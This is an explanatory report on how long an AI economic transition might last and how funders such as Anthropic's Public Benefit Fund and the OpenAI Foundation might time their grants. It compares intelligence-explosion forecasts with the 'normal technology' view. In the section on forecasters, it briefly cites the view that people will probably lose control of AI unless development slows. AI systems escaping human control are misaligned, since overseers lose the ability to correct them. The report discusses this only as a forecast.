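# How Long an AI Economic Transition Would Last, and Whether Need Would Peak in a Short Window

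## What a transition's length means, and why funders need to estimate it

An AI economic transition is the period in which artificial intelligence changes which work employers pay people to do. It starts with the first large displacement of workers and ends once jobs, incomes and institutions have settled. No one knows how long it would last. On the compressed-transition view, AI speeds up research and brings about decades of change in a few years. On the normal technology view, AI changes the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly.

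The length of a transition bears on whether funders should spend heavily over a few years or spread their grants over decades. Several foundations and donors now face this decision. Much of their wealth is in shares of AI companies, and they have promised to give a great deal of it away.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to the New York Times story excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). As an illustration that ignores investment returns, that amount would pay for grants of about $42 billion a year for four years or about $4 billion a year for forty. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to a TechCrunch count cited in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The four-year plan would therefore add about 7% to the country's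 annual giving while it lasted.

An endowment is a pool of invested assets from which a foundation pays its grants. A spend-down is a plan to give away the whole endowment by a chosen date. Front-loading means spending a larger share of the endowment in the early years than under an even schedule.

### Arrival date, duration and need

The arrival date is the year the transition's large effects begin. The duration is the number of years from the start of those effects to their end. Most job losses may happen in a shorter period, the displacement window, which can end well before the transition does. Suppose large effects begin at the start of 2030, most job losses happen by the end of 2033, and jobs, incomes and institutions settle at the end of 2041. The arrival date is then 2030, the displacement window is four years long and the duration is twelve years.

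Funders care about job losses mainly because of the need that follows. Need is the outside help people require when their earnings, savings and support from public programmes fall short. The need curve plots the amount of need in each year. A peak-need window is a limited run of years in which need is far higher than it was before and than it is afterwards. If need rises sharply and then stays at that level, there is no peak-need window.

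Three hypothetical need curves have the same arrival date, 2030. Each adds up to $100 billion of need above the 2029 level by the end of 2054. These figures are not forecasts.

| Years | Short peak ($bn) | Long low rise ($bn) | Step up that never falls ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030–34 | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| 2035–39 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| 2040–44 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 2045–49 | 0 | 25 | 20 |
| 2050–54 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
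| After 2054 | 0 | 0 | 20 in every five years |

The short peak could happen if firms automated a large amount of office work within three or four years and most of the people who lost their jobs had found other work or retired by 2040. The long low rise could happen if firms adopted AI one task and one industry at a time. Some workers would lose their jobs every year, but many of those who lost theirs earlier would already have found other work or retired, so the number out of work at any one time would never get very high.

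The step up could occur if AI permanently lowered what some people can earn, so that they and the people who come after them needed help for life. The labour market could settle into this state within five years. The transition would then be over, by the definition above, but the need would continue. A funder therefore has to estimate the need curve as well as the transition's duration.

Only the short peak contains a clear peak-need window. In the step up, need rises and does not fall back. In the long low rise, need eventually falls back, but it peaks at $6 billion a year, compared with $16 billion a year in the short peak. Whether $6 billion counts as "far above" the ordinary level depends on how large that level was, and a funder has to choose a threshold.

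Two advisers could agree on 2030 and still give a foundation opposite advice. Suppose the foundation has $100 billion, again ignoring returns. If it spends $20 billion in each five-year period and the short peak occurs, it covers a quarter of the need in 2030–34 and still has $60 billion when the extra need ends. If it plans for the short peak and the long low rise occurs instead, it spends $80 billion in five years when only $10 billion is needed, and runs out of money in 2039 with $65 billion of need still to come. Under the step up, the same plan also runs out in 2039, when need is no lower than it was at the start.

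### Concentrated spending and early spending

Concentrated spending puts most of a fund's grants into a few years, while early spending means making grants soon. The two are easy to confuse because a fund that gives away everything in the next four years does both. How concentrated the grants should be depends on how long the need is expected to last, and when to make them depends on when the need is expected to arrive.

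A foundation that expects a four-year window of need starting ten years from now should keep most of its endowment invested for a decade, then spend heavily for four years. A foundation that expects a twenty-five-year transition to begin next year should start spending soon but spread its spending out. Front-loading in the strong sense, with most of the endowment spent in a few years, suits a window that is both short and close.

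The mistake to avoid is an inference from speed to urgency. Someone may become convinced that AI will displace workers abruptly, and conclude that the money must go out at once. But an abrupt change can still be a long way off, and a foundation that spent down before it happened would have nothing for the people it meant to help. (Grants that prepare people and institutions beforehand are a separate matter, with their own case for an early start.)

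### The money at stake

#### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced this fund on October 18, 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its initial public offering (IPO). Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the two documents, found that the S-1 treats the contribution of 846,840,960 shares as done and does not mention a stockholder vote. The shares are Class N stock, which, according to the S-1, carries no vote except where the law requires one and generally converts to ordinary voting shares when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

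By Canelakes's figures, the stake was worth about $74 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) that by December 4 the shares were about 45% above their $83 offer price. At that price, about $120 a share, the fund's stake was worth roughly $102 billion.

The stake can also grow, because Anthropic's board may choose to add up to 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 50% above the offer price. Under the terms that Token Runner quotes, the shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, which is more than four months of trading, and their average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it. Reaching three milestones could raise the fund's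 stake from 5% of the company to 11%.

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns, not a 501(c)(3), the usual form for a US charity. Anthropic says it chose this form for flexibility, because the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or distribute money directly to "specific populations". In the announcement, Anthropic gives AI's effects on the labour market as one example of what the fund could address. It says it has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing these effects, and that "bolder approaches may be needed". Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic has not specified those approaches or said whether the fund would pay affected workers directly.

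The company's board decides what the fund distributes until it approves a separate governance structure. In late October, the Associated Press reported that the AI companies had not settled how their sharing plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries (ABC News, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, 2026). Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but told the agency that it was hard to discuss because it was "all so abstract".

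#### The co-founders and employees of Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In October, their stock was worth about $99 billion at the last private share price, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the offer price, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). By the same calculation, it was worth about $162 billion at the December 4 share price.

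The founders' pledges are the largest sum connected with Anthropic and the least certain. Canelakes reports that the registration statement describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they are not legally binding. Their timing, amounts and recipients are undecided. The founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the November 18 prospectus, although they may be able to sell some after about 180 days.

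Employees are another source. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated their pledges at about $23 billion and the matching shares at about $53 billion, at a price of $95. Many of these employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027.

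#### The OpenAI Foundation

The $167 billion in the foundation's tax filing consisted of about $140.2 billion in equity in the for-profit company and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. In October 2025, OpenAI put the foundation's stake at about 26%, excluding those rights. According to the Times, the value had almost certainly risen during 2026. The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board, as Olson points out, so it controls the company as well as making grants.

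The OpenAI Foundation's purposes are broader than helping displaced workers. Its three initial priority programmes include life sciences and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), a post on a Chinese finance blog, gives $25 billion as the initial commitment to health and AI resilience together. The post was written by AI from public information, so the figure needs some caution. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 US nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism. Some of these may well help people who lose work to AI, but the grants are for exploring how AI can strengthen the nonprofits' work, not for income support.

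The foundation's payments have been small next to its assets. It gave about $41 million in 2025. In the eight months to early December 2026, it approved $1 billion of commitments and has paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). If it kept approving grants at that rate, about $1.5 billion a year, its $167 billion would last more than a century even without investment returns.

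#### Payout schedules

As of early December 2026, none of these givers had published a payout schedule. Canelakes found no distribution timetable for Anthropic's fund, and the founders have set no dates. The OpenAI Foundation has announced programmes and amounts but not how much of its endowment it plans to spend each year. The law doesn't set a schedule for them either. US tax rules require private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets each year, but Anthropic's fund is a company subsidiary and the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation. Some of the employees' shares will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants over time, and these have no annual payout requirement. These givers could therefore still choose to spend the money over a few years or over several decades.

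Opinions differ on how quickly donors will spend. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that the sense of "extreme peril" around AI should make this group of donors act more urgently than earlier ones. He also said few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose founders were early investors in Anthropic, has said it wants to spend faster because it expects much more money to arrive.

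Funders who want to spend quickly may not be able to. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that philanthropic capital is hard to put to use, and that having it does not guarantee it will be used. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, faces a practical limit because its recipients need mobile phones to receive the transfers. So in 2026 it raised investment to build a supply chain for many more phones, before it knew whether the extra donations would come.

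## Estimating the length if AI speeds up its own development

The compressed-transition view starts from the prediction that AI will take over the work of improving AI, and then most of the thinking in other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought researchers MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), argues for it in detail and concludes that AI will probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

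The argument has four steps. First, AI does AI research. Second, total research effort then grows far faster than the human workforce could. Third, other technologies advance as a result. Finally, robots and automated factories extend the change to physical work.

### AI doing AI research

AI systems could find better ways to train AI, and the resulting systems could find further improvements. This cycle can move quickly when the improvements are in software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build. The fastest scenarios therefore rely on software improvements alone.

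The acceleration could also stop. Suppose the first AI researchers double the performance of the next generation, but that generation achieves only a 1.5-fold improvement, and the one after it achieves even less. Progress would jump and then slow down. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance of that.

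Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation at Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

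If AI progress held steady at twice the pace, ten years of progress would take five years, or about seven at 1.4 times the pace. Both speed-ups are much smaller than the tenfold speed-up across technology as a whole needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. The pace may keep rising, though, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop that over the next year.

### A century of progress in a decade

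MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work. In early 2025, they estimated that the computing power needed to run an AI model of a given ability was falling about 10-fold a year, while the computing power available to run such models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of "AI researchers" to grow about 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so AI research effort could grow about 600 times as fast.

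Growth this fast adds little to the world's research until AI is already doing a substantial share of it. Suppose AI's research effort equals 0.1% of the human total. It would equal 2.5% after one year, 62.5% after two, and more than fifteen times the human total after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the research effort of all human researchers within two decades, and quite possibly within one. Their decade of rapid progress starts soon after that.

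More research effort does not bring progress in proportion. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and when many of them work at once they duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 reflects duplicated research, and −2.4 reflects the increasing difficulty of new discoveries. For technology to advance ten times faster, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40% a year to offset the increasing difficulty. After a decade, research effort would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 620 times its original level.

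| Research effort | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers alone | 1.04x | 1.5x |
| Needed for a century in a decade | about 2x | 600x to 1,000x |
| Needed if experiments and equipment hold research back | about 2.5x | 10,000x |
| Conservative case for AI | 5x | 10 million x |
| Aggressive case for AI | 25x | 100 trillion x |

The conservative case assumes that training runs stop growing and that software improvements never speed up further improvements. The model still gives more than 300 years' worth of progress in ten years. The argument therefore does not require an intelligence explosion, but it does require that AI can do almost all of the thinking in research and that thinking is the main limit on progress.

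The second requirement is open to doubt. Researchers may run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence, so extra effort would add less and less. MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version of the model with this feature, which they credit to Phil Trammell. In it, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes technology grow by about 20% a year. That is above the 15% threshold for a tenfold speed-up, but this version leaves out the increasing difficulty of discovery. They concede that under these assumptions the case "no longer seems clear". They still think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, but much depends on how far experiments can be run in parallel.

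### Technological and industrial explosions

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a technology explosion as a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress, and an industrial explosion as a rapid and sustained rise in the growth rate of physical production. An industrial explosion requires robots that can do almost all skilled manual work, so that factories can build more factories without running short of workers.

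A technology explosion would mainly threaten desk jobs, while an industrial explosion would threaten manual jobs as well. The two explosions could be years apart.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give two estimates of how fast industry could grow. Power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting the time to get permits. If automated factories took two years to build copies of themselves and used three-quarters of their capacity for this, their number would double about every two and a half years. Robots might multiply faster. A $100,000 robot that worked almost around the clock could do work worth about $250,000 a year and pay for itself in less than six months, so investors would have a strong reason to build more. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

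### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) briefly describes AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI can carry out research tasks under human direction at the start of 2027. It then runs open-ended research projects by itself, and later learns to improve itself faster than people can follow. Going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) takes about a year.

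The scenario was one detailed story of how events could go, and even then its authors forecast somewhat later dates. They have since revised their forecasts several times. Around the start of 2026, they expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in April one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

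In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved the dates earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. By "superhuman AI researcher" they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

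METR's report was their main reason. They calculate that AI now progresses 1.7 times as fast as it used to, which puts the speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They have not settled on why the model was wrong, so the new dates also deserve some caution.

These forecasters have changed their minds far more about when the change will start than about how long it will take, though the comparison is rough because the milestones differ. Their forecast arrival date for the most capable systems moved by about six years in under a year. In the original scenario, AI went from research assistant to superintelligence within a year. At the start of 2026, the forecast gap between autonomous coding and superintelligence was about one to four years. The November forecast implies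 less than a year between a superhuman researcher and AI that can do all white-collar work.

### Getting a duration from arrival dates

Most published forecasts give the date by which AI will be able to do something. A funder can use them to estimate the length of the transition by taking one forecaster's dates for two milestones and subtracting the earlier from the later. Two useful milestones are AI that matches the best human experts and the full automation of work.

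Both dates should come from the same person. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects expert-level AI by 2030, and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Subtracting the first date from the second gives ten years, but neither of them has forecast that length.

#### Patel

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. If AI matched the best AI researchers at the start of 2027 and the best experts in every field at the start of 2030, the gap would be three years. Patel's reasoning suggests a shorter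 gap, because he thinks automated research would compress a great deal of progress into a single year. He gives no date for the full automation of work.

#### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed their forecasts on Patel's podcast in November 2026 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and he expects superintelligence the same year, so the gap between his two milestones is less than a year. But he thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially. Grants for displaced workers would be of little use if that happened. A funder who plans around Kokotajlo's gap is therefore planning for a case he considers less likely, in which AI advances that fast and people stay in control.

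Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He doubts that AI systems could keep improving themselves for long with a fixed supply of computing power and data. He forecasts full automation in 2040 but gives no median date for expert-level AI. If that median is 2029 or later, as the 20% figure suggests, the gap between the two is at most about eleven years. If it were 2033, the gap would be seven years.

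#### Forecasts with one milestone

Some forecasts estimate when superintelligence would arrive but not how long its economic effects would then last. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration METR measured kept compounding, but calls this a naive extrapolation. These forecasts are strong reasons to consider an early arrival.

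| Forecaster | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research, 2027 | Superintelligence, 2027 | Less than 1 year |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers, 2027–28 | AI matches the best experts in every field, by 2030 | Up to about 3 years |
| Erdil | Expert-level AI, probably 2029 or later | Full automation, 2040 | At most about 11 years |
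| Christiano | None | Superintelligence, one-in-three chance within a year | Unknown |

#### Medians can mislead

Subtracting one median date from another does not always give the median gap. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely. In the first, expert-level AI arrives in 2027 and full automation in 2031. In the second, the dates are 2030 and 2045, and in the third they are 2040 and 2041. The median dates are 2030 and 2041, which are eleven years apart. The gaps in the three futures are four, fifteen and one, so the median gap is four years.

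Asking forecasters about the gap directly is better. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically within a given time after "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can outperform human workers at every task. The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, the same as in earlier rounds going back to 2016. Most of the probability therefore lay between two and thirty years, a far wider range than Patel's or Kokotajlo's. The survey is now nearly three years old, and its respondents had not seen the results of 2026.

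### What the mathematics results show

Patel changed his mind partly because of AI's progress in mathematics. By his account, AI could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 it could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million prize, in 88 hours.

This is good evidence that AI's ability in a field can jump within two years. Patel thinks it also bears on AI research, because the two kinds of work are alike. AI is especially good at problems with answers it can check, and AI companies can test whether a new training method works. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less for AI companies, which mainly want methods that work and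 have made a decade of progress without much new theory.

The results are much weaker evidence about the speed of economic change. A mathematician can check a proof without a laboratory, a factory or a licence. Few people prove theorems for a living, so automating it entirely would put few out of work. MacAskill and Moorhouse had already predicted that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. The faster fields have sped up as predicted, but the prediction about slower fields has not yet been tested.

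### From capability to physical and regulated work

The weakest step in the compressed-transition argument is the one from AI that can do a job to AI that is widely used to do it. There is a gap between the two even in office work. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks it is wrong to assume that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) explains that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits how productive they are. Kokotajlo expects automated research to remove such limitations fairly quickly. Employers would still have to reorganise their work around the new systems, which could take much longer.

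MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the worry about slow fields by pointing out that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could happen in a decade even if medicine did not advance at all. This argument applies to technology but not to jobs, because a breakthrough in computational biology does not replace a nurse or an electrician. Fields that advance quickly can also shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, which leaves a larger share of spending and work in the slow ones.

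Rules and procedures add further delay. During the pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country that waived its permits and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry, so others would feel strong pressure to follow. That is plausible for factories that export their goods, but less so for hospitals, schools and courts, which mostly serve people nearby and face little foreign competition.

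Robots also take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse put production of humanoid robots at perhaps 10,000 units in early 2025. Reaching 100 million a year, about the number of cars the world makes, would take a little over 13 doublings. That would take about seven years if production doubled every six months, or about 33 years if it doubled every two and a half years, their figure for automated factories. These estimates are illustrative, and production may already be higher by the time robots are capable enough. Starting from 100,000 a year, the range would be five to 25 years.

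Delays of this kind change the milestone-gap method. The gap between two milestones equals the duration only if both take equally long to affect the economy. Otherwise:

duration = milestone gap + (deployment time of the later milestone − deployment time of the earlier one)

Suppose AI matches the best office workers in 2029 and robots match skilled manual workers in 2031. If employers take two years to adopt the AI widely and ten years to adopt the robots widely, the large effects begin in 2031 and end in 2041. The milestones are two years apart, but the transition lasts ten years, and longer if incomes and institutions take more time to settle. It could also begin earlier, since many jobs do not require AI as good as the best workers.

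Need might therefore come in two waves even if AI advances as fast as Patel and Kokotajlo expect. Office workers would lose their jobs first, perhaps within a few years, and manual workers later and more gradually. Some office workers might take manual jobs in between. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to direct human workers in running experiments and building the first robots, which would raise demand for manual work for a while. To help in both waves, a funder would have to hold some money back during the first.

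### Slowing AI development on purpose

The shortest estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues make their forecast conditional on this, as does Christiano, and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a path on which the world keeps scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. But several people with influence over the pace of AI development now want to slow it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists serious economic disruption among those risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Karpf asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

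Amodei followed this in November with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI in general. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues want to go further, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

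Limits that stayed in force during the transition would lengthen it, while limits that ended before the large economic effects began would delay its start and might not change its length. For example, suppose eight generations of models separate AI that can do most office tasks from AI that can do nearly all work. A rule that added three months to each generation would widen that gap by two years.

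Even with limits on new models, employers could still adopt existing ones. Jobs would continue to disappear, but workers and public programmes would have more time to adjust before the next large jump in capability. Need would therefore probably be closer to the long low rise than to the short peak.

The chance of a slowdown depends on politics as much as on technology. Amodei calls his proposals an early outline, and he also wants the United States to seek coordination with China. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect strong economic and military pressure against slowing down, since countries that held back could fall behind. A funder that uses one of the short forecasts has to add its own estimate of how likely governments or companies are to slow AI down, and by how much.

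## Estimating the length if adoption sets the pace

On the normal technology view, the transition lasts as long as people and organisations take to change how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They call this the median outcome but give no probabilities.

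Narayanan and Kapoor's category of "normal" technologies includes major ones such as electricity and the internet. They accept in the same essay that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they disagree with the compressed-transition view about what happens once a capability exists.

### From a new capability to changed jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new capability to its economic effects into four stages. Developers improve what AI models can do, companies build products from the models, early users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The last two stages make up diffusion. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists different speed limits for each stage.

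One limit on advances in capabilities, such as new large language models, is herding, the tendency of researchers to crowd into the same few ideas. Another is the need to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of training against itself. Self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, and Waymo's took about 20 years, as Steve Newman points out in *Lab vs. Life* (2025), his analysis of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor think most work is more like driving than chess. If so, developers would have to wait for people to use one version of a system before they knew how to improve the next.

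A product such as an AI code editor has to work reliably, which even a capable model may not do. In an example Newman quotes from the essay, the hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

Early adoption begins when individuals try AI products, for instance by making simple apps. They have to find uses for the products, learn what goes wrong and decide how far to trust the results. In a 2025 interview with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan gave the example of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. About a year after the first one came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used such a model on a given day.

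Adaptation takes longest. Today a business software company writes one program, and thousands of clients adjust their work to fit it. Narayanan told O'Reilly that if AI could write complex business software from a prompt, developers would instead work with each client to generate software for each team. He expects that change to take decades and thinks it depends little on how fast AI improves. Laws and institutions can take even longer to adapt. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

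Researchers measure each stage differently, using benchmarks for capabilities, experiments on users' productivity for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for adaptation. A funder who follows only benchmarks will learn when AI can do a job, but very little about when employers will stop paying people to do it.

### Why a breakthrough would not change the estimate

Interest in the essay surged in 2025 after GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, called this strange. Their forecast is based on the assumption that the later stages take a long time whatever the models can do, not that AI progress will slow down. Neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should therefore affect support for it.

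They also think AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job. Earlier software has already automated much of what was easy to automate, and regulation or other outside constraints often cause the delays that remain. In highly competitive fields such as law, both sides may use AI to do more work rather than finish sooner.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AI that can do most office work becomes available in 2031, and three groups of employers adapt to it at different speeds.

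| Employers | Years until large job losses begin | Years until they end | Share of all job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centres and routine office work | 2 | 7 | 30% |
| Law, finance and other professional services | 6 | 16 | 40% |
| Hospitals, schools and government | 12 | 30 | 30% |

The job losses begin in 2033 and end in 2061, so they last 28 years. If a breakthrough brought the AI forward three years, to 2028, the losses would run from 2030 to 2058, which is still 28 years.

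The length of a transition depends on the difference between how long the quickest and slowest employers take to adapt. If every employer took exactly 20 years, nothing would happen for 20 years and then everything would happen at once. Slow adoption alone therefore does not make a transition long, and a funder who accepts the normal technology view still has to estimate that difference industry by industry.

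If each group's losses are spread evenly over its years, half of all the losses in the example happen in the first nine years. A funder who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the transition would take decades could still have reason to spend more in the first decade.

### Deployment and diffusion

Deployment means making a capability available to users. Diffusion depends on how many people use it, how much they use it and what they use it for. A company can add a new model to a chatbot overnight and reach hundreds of millions of people, so deployment can be almost instant while diffusion takes years.

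Counts of users can hide this difference. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, according to a study cited in the essay, which Newman quotes. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. These figures are old, and people may use AI much more intensively today, but a funder should still ask about hours and tasks as well as users.

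Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar criticism of a popular chart, which shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than other well-known services. They consider the comparisons unfair because Instagram, Facebook and Twitter became useful only as other people joined, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and required a subscription. The chart also ends after two months, which is long enough for curious people to try a new app but too short for anyone to reorganise their work around it. ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later.

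The research group Epoch AI cites the same milestone in *After the ChatGPT Moment* but concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most earlier technologies. The slowdown that Narayanan and Kapoor noticed did not last. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Epoch AI has the stronger argument about how fast people started using AI, but the chart does not show how fast AI changes their jobs.

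Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster. People who went online in the 1990s first had to buy a computer, and by then many had already tried the internet at work or at a friend's house. Now a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and people have to decide straight away whether to use it.

### Their position in 2026

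In 2025, Narayanan told O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual pattern of adoption, because an AI system that redesigned itself would still face external obstacles such as laws, customers' habits and the need to test products in use. But a footnote in the guide says that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

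By July 2026, this exception had become part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He said he was not very worried about this. In his view, no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although future jobs will be radically different.

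In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than capabilities will. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to measure progress towards it using open-ended research tasks that a computer cannot easily mark. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers AI agents produced.

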